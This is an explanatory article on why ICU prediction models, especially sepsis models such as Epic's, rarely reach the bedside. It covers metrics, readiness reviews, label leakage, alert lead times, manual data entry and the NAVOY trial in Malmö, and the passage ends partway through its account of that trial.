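# Putting AI prediction models to work in intensive care: why integration is harder than building the model

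## What an intensive care prediction model is and how few reach patients

An intensive care prediction model is software that uses a patient's data to estimate the risk of a future event, such as sepsis within the next three hours, kidney failure within two days, or death before discharge. Many of these models predict sepsis, which is organ damage that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes out of control. Sepsis can kill quickly and early treatment helps, so a few hours' warning could be very valuable. Researchers publish hundreds of prediction models a year, but hospitals use very few of them at the bedside.

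### The unit, its staff and its data

An intensive care unit (ICU) cares for people whose organs are failing or may soon fail. *The Role of Palliative Care in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* quotes the World Federation of Societies of Intensive and Critical Care Medicine's definition, which includes specialised doctors and nurses, closer monitoring than elsewhere in the hospital, and machines that support failing organs, such as a ventilator for the lungs.

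In Japan, according to *Hospital and regional variations in intensive care unit admission*, an ICU has one nurse for every two patients, a step-down unit (for patients between ICU and ward level) has one for every four or five, and a general ward has one for every seven or ten. These ratios affect how much a prediction model can add. An ICU nurse is usually within sight of the patient, and the monitor already sounds alarms, whereas on a ward a model's alert may be the first warning staff get. A result from a ward therefore may not hold in intensive care.

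*Standardized Comparison of Voice-Based Information and Documentation Systems to Established Systems* estimates that an ICU patient produces more than 1,000 data points an hour. At the health system described in *Health Care and Precision Medicine Research*, bedside monitors transmit on up to 892 channels and ventilators on up to 45, every one to five seconds. Laboratory results, drug doses, scans and nurses' notes add to these data, which are rarely kept in one place. *Requirements for a Bespoke Intensive Care Unit Dashboard*, an interview study from the COVID-19 pandemic, describes information scattered across applications, devices and paper.

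The electronic health record (EHR) is the main software hospital staff use to order, record and view a patient's care, including tests, laboratory results and nurses' observations. Over 99% of US non-federal acute care hospitals had a certified EHR by 2024, according to the government statistics in *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*. Fifteen years earlier, fewer than 10% had a fully electronic system. That change gave researchers a large supply of past patient records.

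### How researchers build a model

Most models start from archives of past patient records that are cleaned and complete. The best-known archive is MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), which holds records from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the current generation. According to PhysioNet, the repository that distributes it, the data come from a custom hospital-wide electronic health record and a separate ICU system, and cover patients admitted to the emergency department or an ICU between 2008 and 2022. Its makers removed identifying details and reorganised the tables for research. The archive covers about 365,000 people and 94,500 ICU stays, according to *M3*, a paper on software for querying it.

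Suppose a team wants to predict sepsis. It first picks a population, perhaps all adults who spent at least a day in the ICU, and writes a rule that marks which of them developed sepsis and at what hour. It then gathers each patient's measurements from before that hour and decides how to handle missing values. Next it chooses a model, which could be anything from logistic regression (a weighted sum of risk factors) to a neural network, and adjusts the model's weights until the estimated risks fit the recorded outcomes as well as possible. For internal validation, the team tests the model on patients it kept out of the fitting. External validation repeats the test on patients from another hospital or another period.

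A researcher with access to the archive can do all of this without entering an ICU. Archived data can also make the model look better than it would in live use, because they may include values that staff entered or corrected hours later, while a live model has only what the EHR holds at the moment of prediction.

Of 1,215 recent studies that developed an AI model for adult ICUs, 46% used a version of MIMIC, a public archive, and another 37% used records from the researchers' own hospitals (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025, *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*).

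### How to read a model's performance

A model produces a risk score, and a hospital that wants alerts must choose an alert threshold, the score above which the software notifies staff. Take 100 invented ICU patients, ten of whom go on to develop sepsis, and a model with its threshold already set:

| | Sepsis followed | No sepsis followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alerted | 8 | 18 | 26 |
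| Model did not alert | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true events the model flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-events it leaves unflagged: 72 of 90, also 80%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts followed by the predicted event: 8 of 26, or 31%.

Suppose 10 of 100 intensive care patients have sepsis. A model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would raise 26 alerts, about two-thirds of them false. If raising the alert threshold means the model flags six of the patients with sepsis and six of the others, staff get 12 alerts and the positive predictive value rises to 50%. Specificity also rises to 93%, but sensitivity falls to 60%, so the model misses four sepsis cases instead of two.

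Positive predictive value also depends on how common the event is. If the first model were used on a ward where 20 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 16 of them and 196 patients who don't develop it. About one alert in thirteen would be correct.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarizes a model's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The table contains 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs, and a model with an AUROC of 0.85 would order 765 of them correctly.

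A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk have the event. Halving every score would ruin calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order. With a fixed alert threshold, it would also eliminate many alerts.

Published studies rely heavily on AUROC. In *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues (2025) examined 34 systematic reviews of ICU AI and found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.99 for models that predict outcomes or give early warning. The reviews rarely covered calibration. A hospital cannot tell from AUROC alone how many alerts its nurses will get per shift.

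### How few models reach the bedside

The most detailed count comes from Berkhout and colleagues, who searched for studies on AI for adult ICUs published between July 2020 and June 2024, screened more than 11,000 records and kept 1,263. Their review updates *Moving from bytes to bedside* (van de Sande, van Genderen and colleagues, 2021), which covered 494 studies up to July 2020.

Both reviews graded each study on a scale of nine technology readiness levels. NASA devised the scale for space technology, and Fleuren and colleagues adapted it for machine learning in intensive care, according to *Machine Learning for Cardiovascular Outcomes From Wearable Data*. Levels 1 and 2 cover identifying a problem and proposing a solution, and levels 3 and 4 cover prototyping and developing a model.

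| Readiness level | van de Sande and colleagues, 494 studies | Berkhout and colleagues, 1,263 studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4: from problem to developed model | 441 (89%) | 936 (74%) |
| 5: external validation | 35 (7%) | 302 (24%) |
| 6: real-time testing, output hidden from staff | 8 (1.6%) | 5 (0.4%) |
| 7: integration into the workflow | 0 | 5 (0.4%) |
| 8: clinical testing | 10 (2%) | 15 (1.2%) |
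| 9: integration in routine practice | 0 | 0 |

Researchers have got better at testing models on outside data, but hardly any better at moving them into a working ICU. The number of studies at levels 6 to 8 rose from 18 in the first review to 25 in the second, but their share of the total fell from 3.6% to 2%. Berkhout and colleagues' yearly figures are slightly more encouraging, with the share above level 5 rising from 1% in 2020 to 3% in 2024.

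Even the figure of 25 overstates the progress of prediction models, since 13 of the studies analysed video or images and only five predicted complications, the category that includes sepsis. Of those five, two hid the output from staff, one was a feasibility study and two measured clinical effect. None of the 25 predicted death, although a third of the studies at level 5 or below did.

These are counts of publications, so they miss hospitals that use a model without writing a paper about it. The reviewers also excluded models whose scope went beyond the ICU, such as the hospital-wide deterioration and sepsis scores that some EHR vendors supply, and did not track individual models across papers. De Cassai, Pettenuzzo and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in intensive care units*, found real-time bedside use in 27.7% of 112 studies, but they had set out to collect practical applications,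 so their sample was much more likely to include models used at the bedside. They too judged most systems experimental. Randomised trials are scarce. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten up to November 2025, and only five of those tested AI.

### Is integration really the harder part?

A common explanation for these numbers is that getting a model to work inside a hospital takes more effort, and fails in more ways, than building it. In 2021, Van de Sande and colleagues proposed a version of this as a possible explanation but did not test it. They suggested that building a model on past records is "relatively 'easy'" compared with producing information that matters for a clinical decision.

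Some evidence suggests that the work changes in kind after level 5. For a model that predicts newborn deaths, *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* lists what moving from level 5 to level 7 would take, including connecting the model to a real EHR, studying whether clinicians can interpret and act on its output, and running a prospective pilot, none of which is modelling. The countries that build the most models also do not necessarily integrate the most. In the adult ICU literature, China produced 30% of the studies at level 5 or below but only one of the 25 above it, while the US produced 24% of the lower-level studies and nine of the 25. Berkhout and colleagues attribute the slow progress to poor workflow integration, cumbersome legislation, slow clinical adoption, weak business cases and a lack of funding, among other things. They took that list from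 earlier literature and did not measure any of these barriers in their 1,263 studies.

Another possible explanation for why so few models reach patients is that many are not good enough to use at the bedside. Berkhout and colleagues assessed 1,103 development studies with PROBAST, a standard checklist for prediction research that covers the choice of patients, the input variables, the outcome and the analysis. They rated 53% at high risk of bias, which means that the reported performance may well be too optimistic, and only 11% at low risk. In the 2021 review, 81% were at high risk, but the low-risk share was about the same, at 12%. The main change was that the share with unclear risk rose from 7% to 37%, because many papers did not report enough for anyone to judge.

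Small sample size was one of the most common faults in the older studies. Under the checklist, a study needs roughly 20 patients with the event for each input variable, so a model with 50 variables needs 1,000 patients who had the event. The median retrospective study in the 2021 review had 1,010 patients in total.

Weak models probably explain a good part of the gap, but not all of it. Berkhout and colleagues rated 118 development studies at low risk of bias. Only 25 studies reached a clinical setting, so at least 93 of the low-risk studies did not. Some of those were too recent to have gone further by June 2024, and some developers may never have intended to deploy their models. A model with a low risk of bias may also not be useful, since a sound estimate of a patient's risk of death may not change what a nurse does. Weak models can be distinguished from integration problems only by looking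 at where particular models fail. A weak model should fail when a hospital tests it on its own patients, while a sound model with integration problems should pass that test but fail later because data are missing, alerts go unread or nobody is available to respond.

### The steps of deployment

A hospital that wants to put a prediction model to work has roughly this to do, in this order:

1. **Choose the prediction.** Staff need an event they can do something about and enough lead time, the time between an alert and the event it predicts.
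2. **Supply the data.** Without an automatic feed this means manual data entry, with staff typing in values that they have often already recorded elsewhere.
3. **Connect the model to the EHR**, so that it runs on live data and its output appears where staff already look.
4. **Test it, get approval and set the alert threshold.** The usual test is a silent run, in which the model works on live data and clinicians do not see its output.
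5. **Fit the output into staff routines.** Somebody has to receive each alert and know what to do next. In the ICU that may be the bedside nurse or doctor; on a ward it may be a rapid response team, the nurses and doctors who come to a deteriorating patient outside intensive care. Go-live, the moment clinicians begin to see the output, belongs here, and with it begins the alert burden, the number of alerts staff receive and the time they spend on them.
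6. **Monitor the model, and correct or withdraw it when necessary.** The main threat is dataset shift, a change in patients, care or recording that makes live data differ from the data behind the model.
7. **Cope with a surge of patients**, such as COVID-19 brought, when the patients, the staffing and the recording can all change within weeks.
8. **Study whether patients benefit.** This comes last, but the hospital has to plan it before go-live, because once every patient is under the model there is no untouched group left to compare them with.

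## Choosing a prediction that staff can act on in time

A hospital first has to decide which event to predict. That choice also determines which patients the model covers, who receives the prediction and what that person will do differently. A prediction is actionable if it leads someone to take a useful action they would not otherwise have taken, in time to help.

### Questions to answer before building or buying

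Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann (2026), in *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support*, give ICU teams six questions to answer about a proposed model:

1. Can we name one clinical decision, and the measure of its success, in a single sentence?
2. Can we measure that success reliably and soon, for instance within the same shift?
3. Is the decision hard enough that clinicians are unsure, but structured enough that a recommendation would make them less so?
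4. Is there a definite action, possible in the time after the prediction, that could plausibly improve the outcome?
5. Would an alert prompt something that staff would not have done from the data they already have?
6. Will the share of alerts that call for no action stay below what the unit tolerates?

If any answer is not yes, the team goes back to discuss or redefine the problem. The questions draw on earlier research into decision support, but the paper applies them only to invented cases, so nobody yet knows whether teams that use them choose better predictions.

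The cases all concern ventilator use. One is software that recommends ventilator settings to reduce deaths within 90 days. The patient record leaves out much of what matters to that decision, such as how much risk the team will accept, and nobody can tell by the end of the shift whether a recommended change was a good one. Vinnakota and colleagues would narrow the task to something like predicting the risk that a patient will need the breathing tube again, and staff find out within a day or two whether that happens. Another case is software that spots a badly placed breathing tube on an adult's chest X-ray. Staff already do this well within minutes, so the alert gives them something extra to check, and each wrong alert makes them trust the software less.

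Even a nearly perfect model can give staff nothing to act on. For example, a patient had septic shock a week ago and is recovering when an alert gives them a more than 50% chance of needing a breathing tube within 48 hours. The doctor finds that the patient looks well. Nurses already record vital signs every hour, there is no clinical reason to increase breathing support, and extra scans would use up resources without changing anyone's mind. The alert might still lead the team to delay the patient's move to a ward. If so, the team should write down that action before it buys the model.

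Asking staff what they struggle with can turn up better candidates. For *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care*, Yildirim, Zlotnikov and colleagues (2024) spent over 40 hours observing three medical ICUs and interviewed 17 care providers about a routine for getting patients off ventilators. A nurse pauses sedation, then a respiratory therapist tests whether the patient can breathe unaided. Trials have found that the routine shortens ventilation and saves lives, yet often fewer than half of eligible patients receive it. Staff turned to other tasks because they were unsure which patients were eligible, when the therapist would arrive and whether the doctor wanted the routine done, not because they disagreed with it. A prediction of who is ready today would have a clear recipient and a next step supported by trials. Yildirim and colleagues also cite interviews in which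 ICU doctors and nurses asked for help with following patients' trajectories and deciding whom to see first, more than for help with treatment decisions.

### Sepsis compared with respiratory failure

Sepsis is a popular target partly because clinicians agree on the main treatment, antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) publishes international guidelines for it. But the urgency varies between patients. An ICU director quoted in CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship* said the latest guidelines moved from a strict instruction to give antibiotics within the first hour towards one that depends on risk.

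Respiratory failure, when the lungs can no longer supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide, is harder to model. An expert panel explains why in *Can we predict the future of respiratory failure prediction?* (Pearce, Nemati and colleagues, 2025). The condition has many causes, which need different treatments, and it often occurs alongside kidney or circulatory failure. Its timing is also hard to establish, because staff do not always accurately record the time of an emergency intubation (placing a breathing tube), and hospitals differ in how sick a patient must be before they intubate. A model that learned one hospital's threshold for intubation may therefore do badly at another.

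Warnings from existing scores for respiratory failure can easily come too late. The ROX index, for patients receiving high-flow oxygen through the nose, divides blood oxygen saturation by the fraction of oxygen in the air they breathe, then by their breathing rate. After 12 hours of this treatment, a score below 3.85 indicates a high risk of intubation. A patient with 92% saturation on 70% oxygen who takes 35 breaths a minute has a score of 92 ÷ 0.7 ÷ 35, or about 3.75. An ICU nurse would already be worried about that patient. The panel's members said that clinicians rarely use such scores, and that scores relying on fast breathing and low oxygen probably detect failure that is established or imminent. Most of them wanted 12 to 24 hours' warning, to allow time for tests and preventive treatment.

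Agreement on how to treat sepsis does not extend to when it starts. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one model silently on 198,494 emergency and inpatient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern US. The model was version 2 of the sepsis predictor sold by Epic Systems, a large EHR vendor. They then scored it against three standard definitions of sepsis:

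| Definition and main use | Encounters with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (clinical research) | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 (US hospital quality reporting) | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event (public health surveillance) | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 | 1.4 hours |

The patients and risk scores were the same in every row, but the median lead time ranged from 1.4 to 4.5 hours. A hospital comparing two products by lead time should first check that both suppliers start measuring it from the same moment.

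### Why a warning may add less in intensive care

In the same silent run, the model's AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in the ICU. Given one patient who would develop sepsis in that time and one who would not, the model gave the wrong one the higher risk about one time in ten in the emergency department and one time in four in the ICU. Dutta and colleagues' explanation is that nearly everyone in an ICU has abnormal measurements and a high risk of sepsis, so the model has less to tell them apart by.

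Epic's original model showed a similar pattern across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful where patients are less ill.

Evidence from patient outcomes supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* pooled 36 studies of automated sepsis alerts, some based on machine learning and some on simple rules. The risk of death with alerts was 0.68 times that with usual care in emergency departments and 0.71 times on wards. In ICUs it was 0.90 times, with a confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.11, so the studies could not rule out no effect there. A smaller benefit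 in ICUs is likely but unproven, because the ICU interval overlaps the other two and only six of the 36 studies were randomised.

Pearce and colleagues' panel pointed out that even experienced clinicians assess patients incompletely at night or when the unit is full. Alerts from an ICU model might still be useful at those times, by showing one doctor which of 20 patients to see next.

### When the model learns what clinicians already suspect

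A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, which checks the blood for bacteria, and a lactate test, which can show that organs are short of oxygen. Both orders enter the EHR within moments. A model trained on past records learns that patients with these orders often turn out to have sepsis, and gives them high scores. The prediction may be correct, but the doctor who receives the alert already suspected sepsis when ordering the tests.

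Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how far a model could get on clinicians' actions alone. They took about 42.9 million hospitalisations at 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018 and trained neural networks on patients' demographic details, facts known at admission and the itemised charges for the first day. The charges showed which tests, drugs and services a patient had received, but the data held no test results, vital signs or notes. For comparison they used published models built on full health records from two hospitals:

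| Outcome | AUROC, charges and admission data | AUROC, full health record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The result shows that a model can reach an AUROC near 0.9 for death without any measurements from the patient's body, so a high AUROC alone is weak evidence that a model will give staff new information. It does not prove that models built on full records rely mainly on clinicians' suspicions. Charges also partly reflect how ill a patient is, since very sick patients receive more treatment. The patients came from all parts of the hospital, and the two sets of models used different patients, so the gaps are approximate.

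Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also describe how such a model could mislead. If a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out after a normal result, a model that responds to the order may keep predicting a high risk.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) explains why standard checks miss the problem. It is a viewpoint article that cites the 42.9 million hospitalisations and adds no new data. Developers usually look for data leakage, where a model uses information that did not exist at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code. A culture order is already in the record when the model runs, so the model passes this check. It may also pass a test at another hospital where doctors order cultures for the same reasons. Yang and colleagues want two questions answered before deployment: whether the information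 behind the model's performance exists when staff most need help, and whether anyone has tested the model without that information.

Yang and colleagues propose choosing a recorded sign that clinicians have begun to suspect the condition, such as the first culture order, and scoring only the predictions made before it. The sign is imperfect because a doctor may have been worried for an hour before ordering anything, and some hospitals order lactate tests routinely. They therefore advise repeating the scoring with several signs. They think a model that fails this test may still be useful, since it may help staff rank patients whom they already suspect of having the condition.

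### Tests of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the original version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression trained on data from three health care organisations, and its inputs included antibiotic use. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre. Part of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic had defined it by the treatment patients received, according to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, while the Michigan researchers used diagnostic criteria. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the onset and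 timing of sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked whether the original model could find sepsis before clinicians did. They used 77,582 adult hospitalisations at Michigan, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. As signs that clinicians suspected sepsis, they took orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then scored the same model over three periods:

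| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before the first order, the model ranked patients no better than chance. At the hospital's alert threshold, it detected one in five sepsis cases, and 95% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis.

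The model's reliance on clinicians' suspicion does not explain all of the fall, because prediction is also harder early in a stay, when there is less data. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that the model depended partly on what clinicians had ordered.

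An Epic spokesperson responded in Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that organisations with other workflows had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. The reply has some merit, since a model can rank patients poorly and still prompt a useful check. But the evidence for the 44% figure is weak. Dutta and colleagues trace it to a before-and-after study that identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff look harder for sepsis after an alert goes live, they record more mild cases, and the death rate among recorded cases falls even if care does not improve. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

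Version 2, which Epic released in 2022, uses a more flexible method based on decision trees, and each health system can retrain it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 emergency and inpatient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. The original model's AUROC on the same patients was 0.65 to 0.84 before they met the criteria. When version 2 flagged patients correctly, it did so a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians' first order, depending on the health system.

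This is an improvement, but the test had limitations. Clinicians saw version 2's alerts during the test, and the alerts may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that later counted as evidence of sepsis. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely, because sepsis rates did not change and the hospitals had used the original model's alerts before. They also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable for them. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. At a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

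Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently, so its alerts could not influence care. They found no loss of accuracy for Sepsis-3 when they counted only predictions made before the first blood culture or antibiotic order, and concluded that the model remained accurate before clinical recognition. But when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This matters because lactate was the most common first order in Kamran and colleagues' data. Part of the fall may be because this restriction changes which patients and hours are compared. Version 2 probably detects some sepsis before clinicians act on it, but how much depends on which order is taken as the first sign of their suspicion. Neither study reports this test for ICU patients alone.

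### How much of the lead time reaches the patient

Suppose a model gives three hours' warning of sepsis when its developers test it on archived data. The figures below are illustrative:

| Step | Minutes used | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| Warning measured on archived data | | 180 |
| Laboratory results reach the EHR | 45 | 135 |
| The results wait for the model's next run | 30 | 105 |
| A nurse or doctor sees the alert | 20 | 85 |
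| They examine the patient and decide | 30 | 55 |

Staff have 55 minutes left to take cultures, order an antibiotic, have it prepared and give it. Running the model every 15 minutes, as version 2 of Epic's model does, would save up to 15 minutes without any change to the model's accuracy.

Lead times measured on live data already exclude the delays for laboratory results and the model's cycle. Dutta and colleagues, for example, measured a median lead time of 3.4 hours from when the live score crossed the threshold. Subtracting the 50 minutes for seeing the alert and assessing the patient leaves about two and a half hours. But a quarter of the flagged patients had 54 minutes' warning or less, which leaves four minutes at most. A team should therefore ask a supplier for the spread of lead times as well as the median, and whether they come from archived or live data.

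A team choosing a prediction should also ask which event the warning time is measured from. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert three hours before the patient met that definition would therefore come, on average, four hours after they wanted to start treatment. Clinicians reading a short case description probably think of sepsis sooner than clinicians on a busy shift, so the real gap may be smaller.

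Predicting further ahead makes the delays matter less. The 125 minutes in the table take up 69% of a three-hour warning but only 17% of a 12-hour one, and 12 hours is the lower end of the range that Pearce and colleagues' panel wanted for respiratory failure. But predictions further ahead are less accurate. In Wong and colleagues' test, version 2's AUROC for individual predictions was 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours and 0.72 to 0.83 for sepsis at any time in the stay. An earlier alert is also more likely to bring a doctor to a patient who still looks well and has nothing yet to treat.

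## Entering data by hand and the staff time it takes

Manual entry is the quickest way to set up the flow of patient data into a model, and it can work for a demonstration or a short study. If the model has to cover a whole ICU day and night, data entry becomes a full-time job for several people.

### Why many published models are web calculators

Researchers who train a model on archived data end up with a working model but no link to any hospital's systems. They can put it on a web page with a box for each input, where anyone can try it. To run it on live data, they need a hospital that will take part, time from its IT staff and usually help from its EHR supplier, so many models get no further than the web page.

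In *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, Nguyen and Mittal (2026) describe a model that estimates the risk of dying in the ICU for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. They trained it on 20,058 patients from the MIMIC-IV archive and tested it on 11,475 from an older version of the archive, where its AUROC was 0.74. The online version requires users to type in all 54 inputs. Nguyen and Mittal call this "not feasible for routine clinical use" and warn that it may introduce errors. They offer the online version as an educational prototype and advise against using it for treatment decisions.

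Filling in the form's 54 boxes takes more work than it might appear, because many of the inputs are extremes or totals from the patient's first 24 hours in the ICU, such as the lowest oxygen saturation, the highest creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and the total urine output. The user has to look through a day of results to find each one. Nguyen and Mittal point out that hospitals normally hold all these values electronically already. Software connected to the EHR could therefore find them in moments.

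They could have shortened the form by dropping inputs, but they kept all 54 because that version predicted best, and they suspect that a smaller model would be less accurate. A researcher comparing models on archived data has little reason to drop inputs, since nobody has to enter the extra ones by hand.

### What the typing costs

If finding and typing one value takes 10 seconds, the 54 values take 9 minutes per patient, and one round of a 24-bed ICU takes 3.6 hours. The atrial fibrillation model needs the values only once per patient, at the end of the first day. If a model with as many inputs updated its predictions every hour, the unit would spend about 86 staff-hours a day on typing, or nearly eleven eight-hour shifts. This would be in addition to the time staff spend on alerts.

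One person entering data by hand could not keep the scores current. By the time they reached the last bed, the first patient's score would be more than three hours old, and some sepsis models aim to give only three hours' warning.

The assumed 10 seconds a value is close to what researchers have measured. Nitayavardhana, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining data recording through optical character recognition*, timed data entry for ICU patients in Australia, Hong Kong and Thailand. The patients were on ventilators and machines that take over the work of the heart or lungs, so they had many readings to record. Typing the readings into a spreadsheet took an average of 6.0 minutes a patient. The counts of photographs and readings imply roughly 40 values a patient, or about 9 seconds a value. The people typing were research staff with no patients to look after, so a nurse who has to stop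 for an alarm would probably need longer.

ICUs accept some manual entry. Many calculate severity scores, which summarise how ill a patient is and let units compare their results. SOFA grades the function of six organ systems, and the Sepsis-3 definition relies on it. APACHE II combines the worst values of 12 measurements from the first 24 hours with the patient's age and chronic illnesses. Entering these 14 items at 10 seconds each would take a little over two minutes. In the Swedish ICU study *Calprotectin as a sepsis diagnostic marker in critical care*, the treating doctors typed in the vital signs and the variables for SOFA and another score, SAPS 3, for the national intensive care registry, while the laboratory values transferred automatically. Spending two minutes once per stay on a registry score is tolerable, but spending two minutes every hour would take 48 minutes a day for each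 patient.

Typing also introduces errors. If staff got one value in 100 wrong, an assumed rate, 42% of patients would have at least one error among their 54 inputs. Some errors would hardly matter, but others could change the prediction completely. Swedish laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre and Boston's in milligrams per decilitre, so a normal Swedish result of 88 corresponds to about 1.0 in Boston. If a doctor typed 88 into a calculator built on Boston data, it would treat the patient as having impossibly poor kidney function. A well-designed form would reject 88, but it would not catch a plausible value from the wrong patient.

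Missing or old values can be just as harmful. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) followed a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in the ICU of Bern's university hospital. Even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the model's risk estimates fell as the latest laboratory results got older, from under two hours to over 22 hours. Staff who fell behind on typing in data could cause the same problem with every input, most likely on the unit's busiest nights.

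Clinicians in other settings expect these problems. *Enabling digital multifactorial risk assessment in primary care* (Taylor, Peek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 reviews of risk prediction tools used mainly by general practitioners. Poor integration with the EHR and daily work was the most common barrier, reported in 11 of the reviews. Clinicians saw the resulting manual entry as slow and prone to error. In *Assessing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of a New System in Clinical Workflows*, hospital staff who assessed a tool for predicting surgical blood transfusions also wanted it to take patient information from the record. One noted that without a link they might face extra work and input errors.

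### NAVOY Sepsis and the Malmö trial

NAVOY Sepsis is a sepsis prediction model for ICUs from AlgoDx, a Swedish company. Inger Persson, a statistician at Uppsala University, co-founded the company and led the research. Persson, Östling and colleagues trained the model on MIMIC-III, the older version of the Boston archive, in *A Machine Learning Sepsis Prediction Algorithm for Intended Intensive Care Unit Use* (2021). Every hour, the neural network predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis, by the Sepsis-3 definition, within three hours. Its AUROC was 0.90 in internal validation and 0.84 on 95 ICU stays held out of development.

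The model has 20 inputs:

- **Fixed:** age and sex.
- **From the bedside:** heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, oxygen saturation, the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, whether the patient is receiving drugs to raise blood pressure, and the Glasgow Coma Scale (a score for consciousness).
- **From the laboratory:** creatinine, glucose, lactate, platelets, white blood cells, urea nitrogen, bilirubin, blood pH and a measure of clotting.

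That is a short list for an ICU model, but each prediction uses hourly values from the previous four hours. The first prediction for a new patient could need up to 74 values, which would take about 12 minutes to type. In practice there would be fewer, because laboratories don't test a patient's blood every hour. Almost none of the patients in the archive had complete data. Persson and colleagues filled single gaps with the patient's last known value. Another team had copied a patient's first measurement back to earlier hours, but Persson and colleagues decided against this because nobody can do it with live data.

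The company then tested the model in the ICU at Skåne University Hospital in Malmö, with SEK 3 million from Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency. According to Vinnova's *Development and clinical validation of sepsis prediction algorithm in an ICU*, the regional health authority let the study start despite the pandemic. *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients* (Persson, Macura and colleagues, 2024) reports that 304 adults joined between December 2020 and September 2021. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to standard care with or without NAVOY alerts. The model made predictions for everyone, but ran silently for the group without alerts.

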